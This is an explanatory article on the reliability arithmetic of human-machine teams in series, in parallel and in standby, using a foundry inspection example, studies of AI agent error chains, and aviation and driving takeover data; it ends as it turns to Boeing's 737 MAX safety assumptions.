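# Reliability of human-machine teams in series and in parallel

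## What it means for a person and a machine to be in series or in parallel

In many jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, a person and a machine work together. A pilot watches an autopilot, and a factory inspector checks parts that a camera system has already inspected. Reliability engineering, which measures how often things fail, has a standard way to estimate how often such a pair will make a mistake. It treats the person and the machine as two parts of one system. They are in series if the system succeeds only when both do their part, and in parallel if it succeeds when either does.

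If neither partner changes how the other works, a person and a machine in series are at most as reliable as the weaker of the two, while in parallel they are at least as reliable as the stronger. Adding the same machine can therefore make an inspector's results better or worse, depending on the rule for combining their verdicts.

### Components, reliability and independence

A component is any part of the system that the analyst does not break down further, such as a bolt, a whole engine or a person. The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) sets out the simplest model, in which each component either works or has failed, and so does the system. A component's reliability is the probability that it does its part correctly on a given case, under stated conditions. R_H and R_M are the reliabilities of the human and the machine, and q_H = 1 − R_H and q_M = 1 − R_M are their failure probabilities.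 A machine with R_M = 0.90 has q_M = 0.10 and fails on one case in ten. Research on human-AI teams uses other names for the same quantities. For example, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls reliability "accuracy" and failure probability "error rate".

Two components fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The same idea applies to two tasks. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a technician who calibrates two gauges and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. The two tasks are independent if the chance of a mistake on the second gauge stays at 5% whatever happened on the first, but not if it rises to 20% after a mistake on the first.

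A system has redundancy when it has more components than the task needs, so that one can fail without the system failing. The example in *Reliability* is a spacecraft with three identical computers that solve the same problem and accept any answer that at least two of them give. One computer could do the job alone, so two are redundant. The extra computers don't protect against an error in a program that all three run. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes active redundancy from standby redundancy, in which some components can sit idle until they are needed. A second inspector who looks at every part provides active redundancy, while a driver who takes the wheel only when the automatic steering disengages provides standby redundancy.

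Engineers draw these arrangements as reliability block diagrams, in which blocks stand for components and lines connect them. A failed component closes every route that runs through it, and the system works as long as at least one route from left to right stays open.

```
Series:      in ---[ alarm ]---[ operator ]--- out

                  +---[ machine ]---+
Parallel:    in --+                 +-- out
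                  +---[ person  ]---+
```

In the upper drawing a single failure closes the only route. In the lower one it takes two.

### What decides the arrangement

"Series", according to *Reliability*, describes how a system responds when a component fails, not its physical layout. A block diagram is neither a plan of the equipment nor a timetable of the work. The chapter gives the example of a stereo with a CD player, an amplifier and two speakers, whose diagram changes with the definition of failure even though the wiring stays the same. If success means that everything works, all four components are in series, and with reliabilities of 97% to 99% each, the system's reliability is 92%. If sound from either speaker is enough, the speakers are in parallel and the system's reliability is 96%.

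Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, made defining system failure the first step of the analysis. The failure might be a weapon that does not explode within a certain area and altitude at a certain time, or a single component that does not meet its specification. The analyst then asks which component failures are enough to cause the system failure. The components are in series if any one of them failing is enough, and in parallel if all of them must fail.

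Two inspectors who work one after the other are in parallel for missed defects. When the first inspector checks every part and removes the ones he sees are cracked, and the second checks the rest, a cracked part reaches the customer only if both miss it. Swain and Guttmann call this human redundancy. Their example is a technician whose companion checks the calibration and catches the mistake.

An alarm and the operator who must act on it are also in series. The operator does not know that anything is wrong if the alarm fails to sound, and the alarm achieves nothing if the operator ignores it. Suppose the operator also reads a gauge every few minutes and could spot the trouble there. The alarm and the gauge are then in parallel with each other, but the operator is still in series with the pair, because neither helps unless the operator acts. Adding more alarms would not make up for an operator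 who does not respond.

The same components can be in series for one kind of failure and in parallel for another. Castanier's *Reliability Engineering* gives students the example of two safety valves placed one behind the other in the same pipe. Both stay open in normal running and close automatically in an emergency to shut the process down. One closed valve is enough to stop the flow, so the valves are in parallel for an emergency shutdown, even though they sit in a line. They are in series for normal production, because both must stay open and a single valve that closes by mistake halts the plant. Adding the second valve therefore makes a failed shutdown less likely but an unwanted one more likely. One diagram cannot show both arrangements, which is why PTC's software manual *Reliability Block Diagrams* notes that a system with several functions may need several diagrams.

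The two inspectors are in the same position as the valves. If either can reject a part, they are in parallel for missed defects, because a cracked part gets through only when both miss the crack. They are in series for false alarms, since it takes only one of them to flag a sound part as faulty.

### A camera and an inspector

Suppose a machine replaces one of the inspectors. A foundry makes metal castings, a few of which have cracks. A camera system photographs and judges each casting, and misses 10% of the cracked ones. A human inspector working alone misses 20%. (These numbers are invented.) So R_M is 0.90 and R_H is 0.80, and out of 1,000 cracked castings, the camera alone would let through 100 and the inspector alone 200.

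Whether the two are in series or in parallel depends on what the foundry does with their verdicts, not on these figures. Suppose the inspector examines every casting, and the foundry scraps any that either partner rejects. A crack gets out only if both miss it, so they are in parallel. Now suppose that, to save labour, the foundry shows the inspector only the castings that the camera has flagged, and scraps only those that she confirms. The camera still goes first and the inspector second, but a crack now gets out if the camera misses it or if she wrongly overrules the flag, so they are in series.

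If each partner judges a casting exactly as it would alone, the parallel set-up lets through at most 100 of the 1,000 cracked castings, and the series set-up lets through at least 200. The exact totals depend on whether the camera and the inspector tend to miss the same castings. The foundry may still reasonably prefer the series set-up, since it takes less of the inspector's time and scraps fewer sound castings. But it should not describe the inspector as a safety net for the cracks that the camera misses, because in that set-up she never sees those castings.

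### What a human reliability figure is

The inspector's 20% is a rate. Swain and Guttmann define the human error probability as the number of times people made a particular kind of error divided by the number of opportunities they had to make it. The reliability of a task is one minus that fraction. The rate applies to the conditions in which it was measured, including the castings, the lighting and the point in the shift. Her chance of missing a particular casting can be different, and may be close to zero for a wide crack and close to one for a hairline. If the foundry changes its alloy and the cracks become finer, her error rate rises even though she is as good at the job as before.

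It also covers only one kind of case. For disease detection, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives each partner two reliabilities, one for when the disease is present and one for when it is absent. The foundry's 10% and 20% apply only to cracked castings, so they don't measure how often either partner rejects a sound one.

"Error" here does not imply blame. Swain and Guttmann define it as any action outside the limits the system can tolerate, including the right action at the wrong time. They exclude sabotage, so their probabilities apply only to people who are trying to do the correct thing and sometimes fail.

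Much of this holds for the camera too. Its 10% is a rate over a class of castings, and a dirty lens or a new alloy will change it. But the human rate varies more when the castings and equipment stay the same. Swain and Guttmann accept that an analyst can treat a person as a component, but they deny that a person is a component like any other, because human performance varies more, both between people and in the same person from day to day and moment to moment. They call the many influences on it performance shaping factors, which include noise, fatigue and badly written instructions. In one of their examples, an inspector of pressure vessels who worries most about safety tends to reject welds that are barely good enough, while one who worries most about production tends to accept welds that are slightly too poor. These two inspectors will have different miss rates even if they have the same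 eyesight and examine the same welds.

For this reason the handbook gives a range with most of its estimates. A sample entry is 0.01, with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02, and Swain and Guttmann allow about a 10% chance that the probability falls outside those bounds.

The evidence behind the numbers is also thin. Most of the handbook's probabilities are extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or the two analysts' own judgement, and they call this "a regrettable state of affairs". Laboratory data are hard to use instead. Swain warned that error rates in real operations are often at least a hundred times lower than in university experiments, partly because experimenters make their tasks hard to get enough errors to compare. One data bank he used multiplied experimental error rates by about 0.008 to allow for the difference, which would turn a 20% error rate in the laboratory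 into 0.16% in the field. With a correction that large, an error in the correction can easily matter more than the precision of the measurement.

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives the usual error rates for skilled actions as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The inspector's 20% is far higher. Spotting a faint crack is probably much harder than turning a labelled switch, and the error rate for one does not predict the error rate for the other.

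### How people entered the calculations

The practice began with weapons. Swain, who worked at the Sandia Corporation in the United States, wrote in 1963 that Sandia had used the general procedure about ten years earlier to estimate how much human errors degraded a nuclear weapon system. The procedure followed the steps of an ordinary hardware study but analyzed people instead of parts. According to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, Swain presented a formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. He and his colleagues spent much of that decade collecting error data, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons, according to the same paper.

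Nuclear power came next. In March 1972, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the commission had recruited to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident (Nuclear News, 2021). A reactor has thousands of safety components, and Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. He would do this using fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the smaller failures that can cause it. The resulting study, WASH-1400, came out in 1975. Swain and Guttmann did the human part, so the fault trees included operators' mistakes as well as equipment failures. Their handbook followed as a draft in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and in final form in 1983.

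According to *An overview of the evolution of human reliability analysis* (2009), the field has been moving since the early 1970s towards a better account of the conditions that lead people to take unsafe actions. The supply of data has not kept up. Swain, who said of his own tables that he "was not Moses coming down from a mountain", told Boring that he was disappointed by how little research had gone into better error probabilities.

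The parallel arrangement has recently appeared in arguments about AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who catches 80% of hazards working with an AI that catches 60%. If the system fails only when both miss the same hazard, the failure rate drops from 20% to 8%, so an AI too weak to work alone could still be worth having. The 8% is projected from the two accuracies, not measured in real cases, and it holds only if the AI's misses are unrelated to the person's. As the paper acknowledges, the person must also act on what the AI points out. That requirement puts the person back in series with the AI's warnings. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* calls a setting "idealized" if neither partner sees the other's output before judging, which excludes an inspector who reads the camera's verdict before picking up the casting.

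## The two formulas and what they assume

In the foundry, the camera catches 90% of cracked castings and the inspector, working alone, catches 80%. Two formulas use these figures to calculate the pair's reliability. Both come from sorting cracked castings into four groups: those both catch, those only the camera catches, those only the inspector catches, and those both miss.

### The series rule and the parallel rule

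In the series set-up, the inspector sees only the castings that the camera has flagged. Out of 1,000 cracked castings the camera flags 900, and the foundry scraps as many of those as she confirms. In symbols:

P(both succeed) = P(machine succeeds) × P(human succeeds, given that the machine succeeded)

This equation holds for any two components. But it needs her success rate on flagged castings, and the foundry only knows her rate on cracked castings in general. If the failures are independent, the two rates are the same. She then confirms 80% of the 900, which is 720, and the equation becomes the series rule:

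R_series = R_H × R_M = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The other 280 cracked castings reach customers.

In the parallel set-up, she examines every casting and the foundry scraps any that either partner rejects. The camera misses 100 of the 1,000. If she misses 20% of those, as she does of cracked castings in general, 20 get past both. The joint failure probability is q_H × q_M, which gives the parallel rule:

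R_parallel = 1 − q_H × q_M = 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98

| Out of 1,000 cracked castings | Inspector catches | Inspector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera catches | 720 | 180 |
| Camera misses | 80 | 20 |

The series set-up scraps only the 720 in the top left corner. The parallel set-up scraps everything except the 20 in the bottom right, so the same two partners let through one-fourteenth as many cracks.

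The gap in reliability between series and parallel systems widens quickly as components are added. In an example from Auburn University course notes, four components with a reliability of 0.95 each have a combined reliability of 0.81 in series and 0.99999 in parallel.

The series rule is the older of the two formulas. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, traces it to the team behind the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. The team relied on Eric Pieruschka's theory that if one element survives with probability 1/x, n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers sometimes call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering.

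Both rules assume that components fail independently. ReliaSoft's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, a reference guide from a maker of reliability software, says to use conditional probabilities if one component's failure affects the others. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, part of a US government handbook, also lists independence among the assumptions of the series model.

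Suppose the foundry can improve only one partner. In series, an extra percentage point for the inspector adds 0.9 of a point to the pair, because she sees the 90% of cracked castings that the camera flags. An extra point for the camera adds only 0.8. In parallel, an extra point for the inspector adds 0.1, since her extra catches matter only on the 10% that the camera misses, while an extra point for the camera adds 0.2. ReliaSoft gives the general rule that the least reliable component matters most in series and the most reliable one matters most in parallel.

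The parallel half of that rule compares equal gains in percentage points, but a point is usually harder to gain at 90% than at 80%. Halving the inspector's miss rate helps as much as halving the camera's, because either one cuts the escapes from 20 to 10.

### Long chains, and where another check helps most

Under the series rule, a job's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its steps, however many there are. Suppose a person and an AI pass a job back and forth over twenty steps, and each step is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free job is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. More reliable steps only delay the decline. At 99% per step, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the chance of an error-free job falls below one half at 69 steps. For 90% of twenty-step jobs to be free of errors, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

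Checking a single step barely raises the reliability of a chain like this. A reviewer who catches and corrects 80% of the errors at one step is in parallel with that step and raises its reliability from 0.95 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.99. The reliability of the whole job rises only from 0.36 to 0.37. Reviewing all twenty steps this way would raise it to 0.82.

Most real systems mix the two arrangements. Suppose the camera and the inspector are in parallel and mark the castings they reject with paint. A human sorter at the end of the line then pulls out the marked castings but overlooks 5% of them.

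```
              +---[ camera    ]---+
castings -----+                   +-----[ sorter ]----- scrap
              +---[ inspector ]---+
```

To find the reliability of a mixed arrangement, the analyst calculates the reliability of each parallel group, then multiplies the reliabilities of all the stages in series. The camera and the inspector together have a reliability of 0.98, and adding the sorter gives a system reliability of 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. Out of 1,000 cracked castings, 69 get through, because the camera and the inspector both miss 20 and the sorter leaves 49 marked ones on the line.

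The foundry would gain more from a second sorter than from a second inspector, even though sorting is easier than finding cracks. A second inspector who also misses 20%, independently of the others, would cut the unmarked castings from 20 to 4 and raise the system's reliability to 0.946, preventing about 15 escapes. A second sorter as good as the first would raise it to 0.978, preventing about 47. The second sorter helps more because the sorting step has no backup and loses more castings than the two partners before it.

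Reliability also depends on how the foundry connects duplicate components. Suppose it adds a second camera and a second inspector, as good as the first ones, to the series set-up with a reliability of 0.72. It could run two complete lines, pass every casting through both, and scrap whatever either line rejects, which gives 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. Or it could pool them, so that a flag from either camera sends the casting to both inspectors and a confirmation from either inspector scraps it. Pooling gives 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.95 with the same staff and equipment. It is more reliable because it scraps a cracked casting even when only the first camera and the second inspector catch the crack, which two separate lines would miss. The notes from Auburn University give the general result that duplicating each component is more reliable than duplicating the whole system, and call it counterintuitive.

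### What changes when the failures coincide

Everything so far assumes that the inspector misses 20% of the defects the camera misses. She may well miss more, since a hairline crack can be hard for both to detect. We can calculate the effect using an identity that doesn't assume independence.

Add the castings that the camera catches to those that the inspector catches. The total counts every casting that both catch twice, every casting that only one catches once, and every casting that both miss not at all. So R_H + R_M equals 1, plus the share that both catch, minus the share that both miss. Rearranged:

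P(both succeed) = R_H + R_M − 1 + P(both fail)

In the foundry, R_H + R_M − 1 is 0.70. Series reliability is therefore 0.70 plus the probability that the human and the machine both fail, and parallel reliability is 1 minus that probability. Each percentage point added to the joint failure probability raises series reliability by one point and lowers parallel reliability by one point.

The table uses the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed joint failure rate divided by q_H × q_M. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a ratio above 1 means they coincide more often than they would if independent.

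| Cracked castings that both miss, out of 1,000 | Coincident-failure ratio | Series reliability | Parallel reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In every row, the camera misses 100 castings and the inspector would miss 200 if she saw them all, so only the overlap between their misses changes. In series, one miss is enough to lose a casting, so the foundry loses fewer castings when more of the misses fall on the same ones. In parallel, the inspector helps only by catching what the camera misses, so she helps less as the overlap grows.

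In series, the inspector never sees the castings that the camera misses, but the overlap still affects the result through the castings she does see. If the camera's misses are harder than average for her, the castings it flags must be easier than average. At a ratio of 3, she confirms 76 of every 90 flagged castings, or 84%, compared with the 80% she would catch overall.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove the same two-way effect for systems of several AI agents. With two components, the series reliability differs from the product by exactly the covariance, which here is P(both fail) − q_H × q_M. They conclude that the independent product is conservative for a series system but dangerous for a redundant one, where it understates the probability of joint failure.

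Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) proved the general theorem in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. They call a set of variables "associated" if any two quantities that never decrease as the variables increase have a covariance of zero or more. Two components that either work or fail are associated if they fail together at least as often as they would if they were independent. For any number of associated components, the probability that all succeed is at least the product of their reliabilities, and the probability that all fail is at least the product of their failure probabilities. The series rule therefore gives a lower bound on reliability, and the parallel rule gives an upper bound. Huseby and Dahl present the result this way in *Lecture 12* of a University of Oslo course.

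Failures can also coincide less often than they would by chance. If the inspector has learned which cracks the camera misses and looks hardest for those, the ratio falls below 1 and the parallel reliability rises above 0.98.

### The limits that hold whatever the dependence

The top and bottom rows of the table are as far as the overlap can go. The two partners can't both miss fewer than no castings, and they can't both miss more than the 100 that the camera misses. So with these two miss rates, series reliability always lies between 0.70 and 0.80, and parallel reliability between 0.90 and 1.00. In general:

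- series reliability lies between R_H + R_M − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of R_H and R_M;
- parallel reliability lies between the larger of R_H and R_M and R_H + R_M (or 1, if that is larger).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Nobody can narrow them without further information, because each bound can be reached by some pattern of failures. In the worst parallel case, the inspector misses everything the camera misses, so she adds nothing to the camera. The two formulas do not account for this possibility.

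The limits are too wide to be useful for a long chain. A chain of twenty steps, each with reliability 0.95, could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. It averages one error per job, so it would never succeed if every job contained exactly one error, and it would succeed 95% of the time if the errors all fell in the same 5% of jobs. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the rule that the lower limit is zero whenever the average reliability of m components is at most 1 − 1/m.

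Measuring the overlap narrows the range. The foundry needs only one more number, which it could get by giving both partners a batch of castings with known cracks, keeping each one's verdict from the other, and counting the cracks both miss. The identity then gives both the series and the parallel figures without assuming independence. Longer chains need more measurements. In four-stage data from Bhardwaj and colleagues, the reliability they could guarantee was 0.25 when they knew how often each stage and each pair of stages succeeded, and 0.41 when they also knew how often each group of three did.

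The overlap can be large. In one of their experiments, two copies of the same AI model worked one after the other on a task, and both failed on 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If the camera and the inspector failed independently, that share would be 7%, or 20 castings out of 280. The experiment involved no people, so it does not measure the overlap between a person and a machine, but it does show that separate components don't necessarily fail independently.

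### Coinciding errors in chains of AI steps

Some recent papers on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, get the direction of the effect wrong. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the independent product as an upper bound on success, arguing that positive correlation between errors "can only reduce" it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that correlated errors make the number of failed steps vary more between runs, and derives from this that success over a long task falls below the independent product.

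Two steps in series are more likely to both succeed when their errors coincide than when their errors are independent. If each step fails 5% of the time, both succeed 90.25% of the time with independent errors and 95% of the time if the errors always coincide. The number of failures per run varies more when the errors coincide because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, leaving more runs with no errors.

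The papers start from the observation that an agent that has made one mistake is likely to make another, so step errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step of agents' runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

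The effect on the chain depends on which error rate the analyst puts into the formula. In an error-free run, no step follows a mistake, so only the 3.0% rate matters, and a twenty-step run would be error-free with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The analyst might instead use the average error rate over all steps, including those in runs that have already gone wrong. If each step depends only on the one before it, that average is about 4.6% over twenty steps, and the series rule gives only 39% error-free runs, which is too low, as the theorem implies.

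*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues that long runs stay error-free less often than a constant error rate would imply, because agents rarely notice and undo an early mistake. But a run with an early mistake is no longer error-free, even if the agent undoes it. The paper's claim would hold only if steps got harder as the run went on, even for an agent that had made no mistakes. That may be true of some tasks, but then the later steps would have lower reliabilities, which is a different problem from coinciding errors.

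The ability to recover does affect whether the job succeeds, because an agent that corrects its mistakes can still finish well. This is one reason observed results can differ greatly from the product. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on single segments of office-style software workflows and on chains of the same segments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, so the product predicts that it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain can pass without meeting every intermediate check that applies to the single segments. The result is therefore evidence against the simple product, but it doesn't cleanly measure how far errors coincide. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

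### An argument that rests on the parallel rule

Assuming independence usually understates the reliability of a team in series and overstates that of a team in parallel. Any argument for adding a machine in parallel, as a second check, therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Nelu Radpour of Florida State University makes such an argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*.

Radpour criticises a 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who built LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. They concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy there because none passed a threshold of 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that such a threshold assumes the AI works alone. In a laboratory it would work with a researcher who also misses hazards, and it would need only to catch some of those the researcher overlooks.

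Radpour supports this with three projections, each calculated by multiplying the two miss rates. The last column below gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for the same accuracies.

| Scenario | Person alone | AI alone | Projected for the pair | Gain over the person | Possible range for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 92% | 12 points | 80–100% |
| Ordinary person, average AI | 80% | 70% | 94% | 14 points | 80–100% |
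| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 85% | 35 points | 70–100% |

The gain in each row is the person's miss rate times the AI's accuracy. In the top row, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI catches 60% of those, which adds 12 percentage points. The night shift gains most because the tired person misses the most hazards. But in that row the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair gains only 15 points over the AI alone.

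The argument works as a criticism of fixed thresholds, because a score for the AI alone can show whether it could replace a researcher but not whether it could usefully assist one. However, the parallel formula can never reject an AI for being too weak. An AI that raised an alarm at random in half of all situations would catch half of the hazards that a person missed, so by the formula, it would raise a person who catches 80% of hazards to 90%. An AI that always raised an alarm would raise anyone to 100%, yet nobody would want to work with either AI. Radpour does consider false alarms, but treats them as operational friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That ranking is fair for a single alarm, but less convincing when there are hundreds and the researcher has stopped reading them.

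The 92% also depends on the person's and the AI's errors being unrelated. Radpour expects this because people and AI fail in different ways. A language model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision or become used to bad practice. These differences make some shared misses less likely, but both partners can still miss a hazard that is hard to see, even if for different reasons. The paper does not measure how often people and AI models miss the same laboratory hazards. If the AI in the top row caught only hazards that the person had already noticed, the pair would stay at 80%.

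Radpour acknowledges much of this, calling correlated errors the most dangerous situation and giving the example of people who defer uncritically to wrong AI outputs. It is easy to add adherence, the paper's term for the person's willingness to act on the AI's prompts, to the arithmetic. If the person acts on only half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards they missed, the gain in the top row is 6 points instead of 12, and the pair reaches 86%. Radpour also calls for benchmarks that measure joint detection, error correlation and adherence directly, which would replace the paper's projections with data.

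It cites some results from real work, including studies in which AI support for doctors cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. These results are encouraging, but they don't test the multiplication. A test would also need the AI's own error rate on the same patients, so that the product of the doctors' and the AI's separate error rates could be compared with the error rate they achieved together.

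### What the parallel figure assumes

The foundry's 98% depends on five assumptions. Each of the following figures relaxes one of them and keeps the others.

1. The failures are independent. If every crack that the camera misses is also one that the inspector would miss, the pair catches 90%, the same as the camera alone.

2. Neither partner changes the other. The inspector's 20% miss rate comes from working alone. If she looks less carefully because the camera has already passed a casting, and misses 30% of those it wrongly passes, the pair catches 97%. A small slip in her effort costs little as long as the camera remains good, but the cost grows with the camera's own miss rate.

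3. Both examine every case. If the inspector has time for only half of the castings that the camera passes, chosen at random, she sees 50 of its 100 misses and catches 40. The pair catches 94%.

4. A right answer always prevails. The foundry scraps a casting if either partner rejects it, so one correct rejection is enough. If the inspector's verdict decides every disagreement instead, the 180 cracked castings that only the camera catches go to customers, and the pair catches 80%, no more than she does alone.

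5. Only misses count. The 98% is a share of cracked castings, and the rule that produces it also scraps every sound casting that either partner rejects. If each wrongly rejected 5% of sound castings, independently, the foundry would throw away nearly 10% of its good output.

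## The person as backup: noticing the failure and taking over in time

The foundry's 98% depends on the inspector examining every casting. Many people who work with machines instead let the machine do the job and step in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach. A person in that role is a standby component, and the parallel rule overstates how much she adds to reliability.

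### A backup that needs switching on

In a standby system, according to *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, the second unit waits until a sensor detects that the first has failed and a switch brings in the spare. The sensor and the switch can fail too. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* describes how a fault that the system does not detect or isolate can spread and bring down the whole system, even with enough working spares. Reliability engineers have recognised this problem since 1969. In the two-unit model in *Reliability Modeling and Switching Decision Optimization for Standby Systems* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the system also fails if the spare does not start within the time allowed.

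A human standby often has to act as the sensor and switch too. She must notice the failure, take over in time, and then do the task correctly. These steps are in series, so the backup fails if she fails at any one of them. Curry and Gai (1976), reviewed by the research organisation MITRE, divided the response into detecting, identifying and correcting a failure. Here, identifying the failure counts as part of noticing it, since a person who knows only that something is wrong may not know what to do.

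When the machine fails, the person may still save the case, so

R = R_M + q_M × P(notices) × P(in time) × P(correct)

Each probability applies only to cases that got through the step before. The product of the last three is the recovery probability, r.

Suppose the foundry lets the camera run the line. The inspector watches its pictures on a screen and can pull a casting off the belt to examine it by hand. Of the cracked castings that the camera passes, she notices something odd about 70%. She reaches 90% of those before they leave the building, and finds the crack in 80% of the ones she reaches. (These numbers are also invented.) Then r = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, and

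R = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.504 = 0.95

The camera misses 100 out of 1,000 cracked castings. The inspector notices the camera's failure on 70 of these, takes over in time on 63, and finds the crack in about 50. The other 50 go to customers, compared with 20 when she examined every casting. The parallel rule is the special case in which she always notices the failure and always takes over in time, so r equals her 80% detection rate.

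Training her to inspect better would help less than the foundry might expect. If she found every crack in the castings she reached, r would be 0.63 and 37 would still escape. Hiring a second supervisor has a similar limit if both depend on the same signal. Suppose she instead relies on an alarm that catches 70% of the camera's misses, and a second supervisor hears the same alarm. If they respond independently and each stops 72% of the castings it flags, r rises to 0.65. One supervisor with an alarm that catches 90% of the misses would do as well. With the 70% alarm, at least 30 castings would escape however many supervisors the foundry hired.

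Doing nothing can also have the same effect as approving. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) considers a system that engages a target automatically unless a person aborts. The engagement proceeds whether the operator checked the target and agreed with the machine or was looking elsewhere, and a log of the outcomes would be the same in both cases.

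### Where the chain has broken

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) collects 37 accidents and other failures, several of which fit the three steps. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were all working on a faulty landing gear light. They did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft slowly descended into the Florida Everglades.

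In two other cases, the autopilot made the trouble harder to see by compensating for it. A China Airlines 747 lost an engine in 1985 and began to roll to the right. The autopilot countered the roll, and the pilot, whose hands were off the controls, did not see that it had turned the control wheel. He switched to manual only after the right wing had dropped, and regained control at 9,500 feet. In 1994, ice on the wings of an ATR-72 near Chicago pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot held it straight until it reached its limit, then disengaged, and the aircraft rolled sharply. By then the failure would have been obvious to the crew, but they could not regain control.

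A machine that stays in control for as long as it can may leave the pilot with little time and an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The chance of recovery therefore depends on when the machine disengages as well as on the pilot's skill.

### Measured takeovers in cars

P(in time) is the chance that the person needs less time than the situation allows. Calculating it requires the distribution of takeover times, not just the average. For example, if drivers take 3 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than 8, P(in time) is 0.9 in a car that gives 8 seconds' warning.

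Measured takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. It also reports that older drivers typically take longer. Individual drivers can be far slower than these means. An earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton found times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent takeovers. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 700 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers would presumably be quicker in an emergency, so the slowest of these times is not a suitable emergency figure.

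Reacting quickly to a takeover request is different from completing the takeover. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the traffic situation redirected their attention and operated the mode switch sooner after a request. But their awareness explained little additional variation in how long the takeover itself took.

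Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) has the largest recent set of road data, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. To study unplanned interventions, Wang and Zhou left out takeovers where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, rather than waiting for the car to hand over control.

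Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

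Even a perfect driver would often produce the pattern counted in that 78.5%, because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes have removed the difference in speed. The figure is therefore not a failure rate, but it does mean that the driver must take over well before impact. A driver who takes control one second before a crash is usually too late to prevent it by braking.

The data cannot be used to estimate P(notices) either. Each clip is centred on a takeover that happened, so the data leaves out cases where a driver should have intervened and didn't. To estimate how often drivers fail to take over, researchers would need to find the occasions when a takeover was needed, including those when the driver didn't take over.

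### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A designer who needs a figure for r and has no data may assume that the person will respond correctly. Boeing made assumptions of this kind for the 737 MAX. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares Boeing's assumptions with the preliminary findings on the two crashes.

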